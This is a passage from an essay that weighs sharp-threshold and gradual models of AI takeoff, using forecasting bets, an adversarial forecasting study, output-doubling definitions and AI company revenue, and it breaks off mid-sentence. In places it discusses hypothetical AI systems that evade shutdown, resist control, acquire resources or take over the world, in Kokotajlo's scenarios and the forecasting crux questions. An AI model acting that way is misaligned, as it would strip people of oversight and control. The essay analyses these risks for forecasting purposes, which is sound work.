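Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

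On this view, AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities improve quickly. Some readers warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood it, because neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to the thesis. In the terms used above, they assign most news about capabilities a likelihood ratio close to 1.

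Narayanan and Kapoor also call their claim "very weak" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. This protects their view from refutation, which is the same complaint Barnett and colleagues make about Yudkowsky's view. But Narayanan and Kapoor do make some definite predictions. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a comment under *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That would be a useful test if the two sides could agree on what "fairly general-purpose" means.

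The gradual model's safety argument is mostly separate from its economic one. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. Readers can accept that AI will diffuse slowly and still reject this. They have some reason to judge the two claims separately, since an AI can misbehave inside the company that built it before any customers adopt it.

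Yudkowsky agrees with much of the diffusion argument. He also expects institutions to keep AI from changing the economy much, but he thinks a sufficiently capable AI will bypass them. An economy that barely responds to better AI is therefore evidence against Christiano's version, but it does little to distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology, though they acknowledged that such self-improvement would make it more likely that they were wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.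 He still denied that anything a company achieves in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2026 conversation with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he again expected the transformation to take decades rather than months or years.

### What the rivals agreed on

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates very quickly. The group expects this progress to be continuous, which puts it closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says the main disagreement is about a self-improvement loop, which the group expects to begin within two to ten years.

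That November the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be broadly a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of research, another part will hold up progress, so research will speed up but not dramatically.

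They also agreed on several forecasts. AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three signatories from *AI 2027* agreed to this "only barely"; their median forecasts for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

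These forecasts can't distinguish the two views, because both sides made them. The authors said they were working on measurements that could.

The differences among gradual models also affect how to read evidence for a sharp threshold. Suppose someone gives the sharp-threshold model 50%, Christiano's version of the gradual model 25% and the diffusion version 25%. The chance that an AI surpasses the best human scientists by a certain date might be 40% under each of the first two and 5% under the third. If this happens, the sharp-threshold model rises to 64% and Christiano's version to 32%, while the diffusion version falls to 4%. The evidence favors the sharp-threshold model over the diffusion version but not over Christiano's, since the odds between those two remain 2 to 1.

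Each version all but forbids some observations, although Christiano himself is less certain than the version that carries his name:

- Christiano's version: AI overpowers the world while output is still growing at its usual rate, or abilities that many companies are paying to improve make huge jumps.
- The continuum of power: AI goes from easy to control to unstoppable with no time in between for people to correct it.
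- Slow diffusion: a result in a lab transforms the economy within a year or two, or somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

Each expects others:

- Christiano's version: weaker AI earns enormous sums, physical technology accelerates before AI can do all of science, and the public is alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrive.
- The continuum of power: AIs sometimes resist control and fail, developers fix the faults in later versions, and serious problems resemble ones that earlier systems had.
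- Slow diffusion: AI does much better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and workplaces take decades to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025.

And each says little or nothing about the rest:

- Christiano's version: the date of takeoff, and whether people will make good use of the warning.
- The continuum of power: how fast the economy grows, and how many months or years AI spends being partly controllable.
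- Slow diffusion: how fast benchmark scores rise, and what the world looks like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to offer scenarios for those years, because they think the outcome depends too much on what people decide to do.

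## Bets and forecasting studies that looked for a decisive question

Lists of outcomes incompatible with each model are more useful if people state their probabilities in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to do this in 2021 and agreed on one bet. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has searched for questions that could settle disagreements about AI risk.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their estimates of the chance that an AI would win a gold medal under contest conditions between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked their credit as forecasters rather than money, and Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet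 with Eliezer*.

Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One reader at first doubted that this met the terms of the bet, but a later commenter reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano gave it, so the gold earned him a ratio of 2, or one bit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned much less:

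$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} = \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Both men expected a miss, so it was worth only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. At 30%, which one commenter chose, a forecaster would have gained 1.9 bits from a win and lost 0.4 bits from a miss.

Neither man could expect to gain much from the bet. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky would have needed about 20 independent bets of this kind to expect a gain of one bit, and Christiano about 25.

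That bit is also evidence about Yudkowsky as a forecaster, not about the sharp-threshold model. Christiano first wrote that anyone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model is right.

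His 8% depended heavily on details of the contest that are unrelated to any theory of takeoff. In some years a contestant can win gold with four of the six problems, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for machines. An AI would also get four attempts, so one easy year might be enough. He therefore thought gold was twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem, which he put at 4%.

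### What a win was supposed to change

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a win would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast and abrupt) takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. He would take a win as a sign that social facts and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, limit takeoff.

In the same post he wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. It was also a weak test of extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. It also did not test whether investors would invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before takeoff, because theorem proving is not one of them.

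The numbers are consistent with each other. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. A miss should then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

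His reasons are harder to reconcile. Christiano's main argument against a hard takeoff is that big jumps are rare where many people compete, and by his own account the bet did not affect that argument. He could still have changed his estimate for another reason. If a burst of engineering effort can bring an ability forward by years, very powerful AI might arrive before weaker AI has had time to change the economy. So the two statements are compatible, but this second reason seems too weak to explain a change of 20 percentage points. He did say "maybe", so the figure is best read as a rough guess.

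He also said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years without being able to solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won only bronze or silver. An AI reached the silver standard in July 2024, a year before the gold. The gradual model predicts that a slightly worse system will come first, but Yudkowsky also expects this most of the time, and medals are too coarse a scale to show whether there was a jump between the two results. The gold medal was therefore probably almost as likely under one model as under the other.

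### The bets they couldn't make

In the comments Yudkowsky listed three outcomes that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- programmers of ordinary ability earn $10 million a year;
- the world economy doubles within some four-year period before the world ends;
- somebody spends $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Christiano didn't recognise two of these as his predictions. He never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. He suggested softer versions, such as training runs that cost $1 billion, though he said these wouldn't refute anybody's worldview. In his experience, worldviews rarely get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

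Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the doubling of the economy, but the question makes an awkward bet. Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world seemed too near to allow four years of growth. Christiano called it unsatisfying to settle a bet right before the end and on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction of his own. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano said he would have loved for Yudkowsky to take the more contrarian side.

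This failure matters more than the result of the Olympiad bet. If the sharp-threshold model gave some event a 2% chance and the gradual model gave it 20%, the event happening would favor the gradual model by 3.3 bits, and its not happening would favor the sharp-threshold model by 0.3 bits. A few such predictions would test the sharp-threshold model severely. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano took nearly all the risk: he stood to lose one bit, and Yudkowsky an eighth of a bit. Someone who spreads their probabilities widely will seldom lose much on a single question, but also predicts little about the near future. One reader remarked that by the time the two had settled on the Olympiad, he had lost track of which models had produced their disagreement.

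### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic search in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 22 people, eleven sceptical of the risk and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Most of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

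Over eight weeks, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's view. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. The organisers asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the best, and about an hour on each of four.

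All the questions concerned the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

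Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the remaining gap.

#### How they measured a question

The organisers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to move their forecast. Let *p* be someone's probability of catastrophe, *c* their probability that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ their probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. The scores match this formula, up to the choice of logarithm:

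$$\text{value} = H(p) - \big[\,c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\,\big], \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that the question resolves yes at 35%. A yes would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and she expects the answer to remove 0.015 bits, about 2% of what she would learn if she were told whether the catastrophe will happen.

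Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the concerned group had a median value of 2.4% of the maximum, and the most informative one for the sceptics had 1.2%. The medians were higher when each person was matched with the question most informative for them, at 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group started from 25% and the sceptics from 0.1%.

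| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk after yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
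| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The compute needed for top performance in a major AI field falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 32% | 2% | 0.3% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible, because respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but each group would still need to find out what that reason might be.

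#### How much of the gap the best question would close

A second measure was how much closer two people could expect their views to move once they learned the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

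A sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and another participant, with the pseudonym Yael, put it at 22.9%. A yes to the study's best question would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and barely change Blake's, widening the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3. A no would lower Yael's estimate to 19.4% and narrow the gap to 19.2 points. The organisers combined their forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, about one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale the organisers used, this was a reduction of 5.35%.

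Most of the expected agreement comes from the case in which evaluators still haven't found these abilities by the end of 2030, which would make the concerned participants slightly less worried. If evaluators do find them by then, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance.

The organisers expected the answer to the question about alignment researchers to widen the typical disagreement by about 10%. A concerned participant would expect to become slightly more worried if the researchers don't change their minds, which is the more likely outcome, while most sceptics wouldn't change their views either way.

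The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that a single decisive question probably doesn't exist, because people who had one would already disagree less. This is too strong, since the full study describes an invented pair who disagree widely about extinction only because they disagree about whether AI will soon cause explosive growth. Settling that question would remove almost all of their disagreement. But the real participants were not like this pair, and disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030.

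### A different division

The division between people who are concerned about AI and those who are sceptical differs from the division between the two models of takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky are both worried about AI but disagree about takeoff. The five researchers in the table's second question include Christiano and Soares, who also disagree about takeoff. A question might therefore distinguish the sharp-threshold model from the gradual one without separating the concerned from the sceptics, or the other way round.

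The disagreements among the concerned participants are more relevant. Some would worry more if METR found the dangerous abilities, because powerful AI would then be closer. Others would worry less, because evaluators would have caught the abilities in time. The second response makes sense only if people have time to act after they see a danger, as they would under the gradual model. Under the sharp-threshold model, the finding would be much less reassuring.

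The participants had similar trouble interpreting disasters. The organisers asked twice about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, with a larger death toll the second time. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version the figure was 17%, below where the group started. Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but both answers are defensible, because such disasters would show that AI is dangerous and also that people had survived a warning.

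Participants also disagreed about how very fast economic growth, which the study defined as more than 15% in a single year before 2070, would affect the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would not change it. Some saw such growth as proof that people can control very capable AI, and others saw it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. Anyone using growth as a test therefore has to say beforehand which interpretation they hold.

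Only the question about compute comes close to being about a jump. A hundredfold fall within a month would break any ordinary trend, and most participants took it as a sign that AI had begun to improve itself. The question ranked second for bringing the groups together, but would have removed only 1.4% of the typical disagreement. It might be a much better test of sharpness among people who already worry about AI, because a yes should surprise a gradualist like Christiano far more than it would Yudkowsky, but the study did not measure this.

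### Better questions, and what has resolved

For *Conditional Trees*, the institute's researchers looked for questions in a different way, by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, with and without each event. The questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

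This ninefold improvement suggests that popular questions about AI are a poor guide to its risks. But the starting amount was very small, so the result may still be small, and the superforecasters were again judging extinction rather than the shape of takeoff. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the questions to the public in August 2024, in a series that runs until 2100.

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030. The METR question and the questions about whether researchers and superforecasters change their minds stay open until 31 December of that year, so each can resolve sooner only if the answer is yes.

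In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. This is some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe, since the participants in the later study saw little connection between the two. When asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics in that study thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did, and learning that it had happened would hardly have changed their view of the risk.

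### Grading a scenario by its pace

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* offers another kind of test, because it attaches dates to events and people can compare those dates with what happens. If a milestone that the scenario places 24 months after publication takes 36 months, progress has been two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted.

Such a grade measures speed. Slowing a scenario to two-thirds of its pace lengthens the time between events but doesn't add or remove a jump. A six-month takeoff would last nine months, which is hardly more gradual for somebody trying to correct a mistake. Neither model fixes a date for takeoff, so the pace alone does little to change the odds between them.

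An average pace can also hide differences in progress between abilities, which would distinguish the models. The average would look unremarkable even though progress might be three times as fast as expected in one ability and almost absent in another.

A series of grades would be more useful than one. The scenario already assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so a steady grade means that progress is accelerating, but later than forecast. If the grade for AI research itself rose from one half to one and then to two within a year, feedback would be stronger than the scenario assumes. That would be evidence about a feedback threshold, but not about whether people could still correct mistakes after AI crossed it.

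## World output and AI revenue before explosive growth

Christiano stated the gradual model in a form that can be tested with economic statistics. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. People who forecast AI often use this as the definition of a slow takeoff, and call the opposite a fast takeoff.

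Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, since 2 to the power of ¼ is 1.19. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. So even Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth about six times as fast as today's.

He said he had set the limit roughly where a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts checked this against estimates of world output since prehistory. For each doubling, it looked for an earlier one that took no more than four times as long, and it found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 24,000 years, but the records for that period are sparse.

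The older exception coincides with the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so it was a slow takeoff by this definition. So one of the two most often cited accelerations in history was fast and the other was slow. Two cases are too few to say much about a third, especially since the estimates for early periods are little better than guesses.

Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world ends. He thinks it is the kind of quantity that stays continuous even when its inputs are discontinuous. His colleague Rob Bensinger argued, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the four-year doubling is far less than 30% likely because many things have to go right for it. AI that can double the economy has to be possible before AI that ends the world, and superintelligence must not arrive within those four years, whether through the weaker AI or by another route. Developers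 also have to choose to build the weaker AI, businesses have to find a wide range of uses for it, and regulators have to let them.

These six conditions aren't independent, since a world in which useful AI arrives ten years before superintelligence probably meets most of them together. Multiplying their probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of the doubling. The product is 12% if each condition has a 70% chance, and 26% if each has an 80% chance.

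Christiano's definition also doesn't cover Yudkowsky's main scenario. If everyone dies while output is growing at 3% a year, output never doubles in four years or in one, so takeoff counts as neither slow nor fast. One reader of the debate guessed that Yudkowsky would assign a probability of 5% to a soft takeoff, 80% to a hard one and 15% to "something else".

A four-year doubling of world output with people still in charge would nonetheless be strong evidence for the gradual model. If its probability is 5% under the sharp-threshold model and 55% under the gradual model, observing it would favour the gradual model by 11 to 1. If it never happens, that would favour the sharp-threshold model by about 2 to 1 (95 to 45), but nobody can know this until takeoff is over.

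### An economy with two parts

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the definition is wrong even for people who expect gradual progress. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part grows steadily but much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until the two are nearly the same size, and soon afterwards it is almost the whole economy. Output figures would then show a sudden takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly.

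Christiano answered in the comments with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and keep it constant, and let AI output *a* grow *g*-fold each year. Total output doubles within a year if

$$1 + g\,a = 2\,(1 + a), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

If *g* is 2 or less, world output never doubles within a year, because the AI part at most doubles and the human part grows by less than that. For larger values of *g*, the table shows what happens before the first one-year doubling.

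| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Growth of total output in the last three of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | 17%, 36%, 67% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | 7%, 20%, 50% |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | 2%, 9%, 33% |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | 0.1%, 1%, 11% |

Takeoff is slow in the top row, where output has already more than doubled over four years, and fast in the bottom two. The exact boundary is 2.97-fold annual growth in AI output, or about 3.2-fold if human output grows by 3% a year instead of staying constant. Christiano's rule of thumb is therefore that takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than threefold a year and fast if more.

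The last column shows how little the label can mean. At fourfold growth, takeoff is "fast", but the world still has a year of 9% growth and a year of 33% growth before the year in which output doubles. That acceleration would be obvious. An economy just on the slow side of the boundary looks almost the same, with the same events spread over perhaps one more year.

In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff on this definition from 30% to 40–50%. He said that almost all of it was for worlds close to the boundary, and that his probability for much more abrupt scenarios had kept falling, to below 10%. He had become more confident of the gradual model, although less confident of his own definition, so the increase was not a concession to Yudkowsky.

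The model also explains why the world economy's current growth does little to distinguish the two camps. If AI output triples each year, it is only 0.4% of human output five years before the one-year doubling starts, and about 1% four years before. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano would expect the world economy to grow at 3% in 2026, unless takeoff is two or three years away.

### Complementarity

AI isn't a perfect substitute for people yet. A programmer and an AI coding tool produce more together than separately, which economists call complementarity. Christiano thinks complementarity could slow takeoff a great deal. For example, AI might do the short tasks while people do the ones that take weeks. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

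A second formula shows why. Suppose total output is not 1 + *a* but

$$\left(1 + \sqrt{a}\right)^2 = 1 + a + 2\sqrt{a}$$

The last term is the extra output from people and AI working together. When AI output is 1% of human output, total output rises by 21% with this term, compared with 1% under the simple sum. The effects of AI therefore begin earlier, and later growth is less steep. If *a* grows fourfold a year, total output now rises 2.7-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff moves from about threefold to about 5.6-fold annual growth in *a*.

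This formula probably exaggerates AI's effect on output. If AI output were 0.1% of human output, which is roughly what AI revenue amounts to today, AI should already have raised total output by 6%, and nobody has found an effect that large. If the economy behaves at all like this, the real boundary is likely somewhere between the two.

A commenter who disagreed with Christiano thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a task can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does half of a job instantly, the job goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from removing the last human steps, which would push the economic effect towards the end of automation. This is a good argument about single jobs, but it is weaker for the whole economy, where some jobs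 would lose their last human step years before others.

Christiano named other things that would slow takeoff. Factories and computers take time to build, so capital would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Doubling the number of researchers also doesn't double the results. He also expected investment in AI to grow more slowly once companies were already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. On the other hand, AI systems might mostly do AI research, which employs only a small minority of people, so they could speed up AI progress when they matched millions of workers rather than billions. That would make *g* rise just before takeoff, whereas the model assumes it stays constant.

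### How fast AI companies are growing

Christiano guessed in his comment that the output of general AI was already growing more than threefold a year. The accounts of the two largest specialised AI companies now allow a rough check of this guess.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Growth was about the same in 2025, when revenue rose by 1,089% to $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

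OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with its figures who put its revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier. The two companies' combined revenue grew about five and a half times. This is a better measure than either company's revenue alone, because some of Anthropic's growth came from customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI. It is still imprecise, since the two have counted revenue differently.

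Growth of that size is far above the boundary in the simple model and close to the boundary even with strong complementarity. If it continued, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. But both companies' growth slowed towards the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold in a year.

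By 31 October, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this figure from internal data that nobody outside has verified. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the run rate was about 19% higher roughly two months later. At that pace, revenue would grow just under threefold in a year, but this estimate is rough because it compares booked revenue with a run rate.

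Reports of OpenAI's recent revenue conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, but OpenAI's chief financial officer later said the company had ended that month with close to $50 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), people familiar with the matter said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. The lower figure is more credible, because an officer gave it on the record and it is more consistent with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. If it is right, OpenAI's recurring revenue grew little, if at all, in October and November.

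Anthropic's own plans also imply much slower growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The company's 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion if its fourth quarter matched the October run rate, so revenue would have to nearly double each year to reach the target. At that pace, the simple model never produces a one-year doubling.

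Whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on the growth rate in the last few years before it, when AI makes up a large share of the economy. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, and the two AI revenue run rates total $131 billion, or a little over a tenth of one percent of that. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would take another six years to match human output. Today's growth rate is a poor guide to the rate six years from now, so these figures barely change the odds between slow and fast takeoff.

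### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor measure of when takeoff comes and how fast it is. In his view, the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI causes both this point and faster growth, but different abilities may cause each, and each follows after its own delay. He sees no reason to expect them to arrive together and thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

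Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change that. World output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth sped up only around 1850. He warns against relying on the comparison. It does show that a large shift in power can come well before growth speeds up. But the conquest took centuries, so it is an example of a gradual change that did not show up in world output.

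He also describes two scenarios in which the definition gives the wrong answer. In one, companies take years to deploy new technology. Weaker AI systems are profitable, several smaller accidents have already happened, and everybody is alarmed, but a hostile AI takes control before the previous few years' inventions have reached the wider economy. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though people had plenty of warning.

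In the other, a government takes over a country's large computing centres and trains a human-level AI in one step. The AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, too much to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Because computers are scarce and the AI still has to get round various restrictions, output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Takeoff is therefore slow, even though there was no warning.

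According to Kokotajlo, Christiano objected that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up growth in the months or years before a much better one existed. This is plausible for software but less so for anything that needs a factory or a permit. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo can even reduce output at first, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit.

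Kokotajlo's other objection applies even if AI isn't hostile. He came to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition mainly because he expected superintelligence soon. Suppose superintelligence arrives in four years and then doubles world output within a year. For takeoff to be slow, output would have to double during those first four years. If it grew by 3% in each of the first two, it would have to grow by 37% in each of the next two. Takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, however smoothly AI had improved. So anyone who comes to expect superintelligence sooner must also raise their probability of a fast takeoff by this definition, even if they have learned nothing about thresholds.

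During the 2021 debate, Kokotajlo gave a hard takeoff a 70% chance as he understood the term and about an 85% chance as Christiano defined it.

Another problem is that measured output depends on which goods statisticians count and how much weight they give each, since they compare the value of goods at constant prices. A forum post on the definition gives an example in which AI makes half of the goods in the basket much cheaper to produce and barely affects the rest. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 55% of what it did, so the same effort produces 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs 50% of what it did, so the same effort produces twice as much. The second world is far stranger, but its measured output is only a tenth higher. Statisticians update their baskets, which changes the numbers, but goods on which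 people spend very little still get little weight.

Christiano partly agrees. He expects some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mostly on how they value AI research relative to other intellectual work. He would prefer to use what hypothetical alien accountants would judge everything on Earth to be really worth, and by that measure he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. No statistical office will publish such valuations, so that version of the claim can't serve as a test.

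All these objections make it harder to conclude anything from an economy that stays on trend. If output never speeds up, that would mostly favour a gradual takeoff without large economic effects over a gradual takeoff with them, and would only slightly favour a sharp threshold. The objections matter less if growth does speed up, because a period of 19% growth would still be very hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view.

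### The revenue test

In early 2023 Christiano proposed a test that could give results sooner. He asked how much money general AI systems would earn before growth became explosive. The gradual model implies tens of trillions of dollars a year, as weaker systems take over more work. The sharp-threshold model implies less, but its supporters hadn't said how much.

So Christiano supplied a forecast for them. He spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million a year, which might be ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradual view. That range contains six tenfold steps, and each step has the same probability of being the one in which takeoff begins. If AI revenue reaches *R* dollars a year without a takeoff, the steps below *R* are no longer possible. The gradual model predicted all along that revenue would get that far, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is

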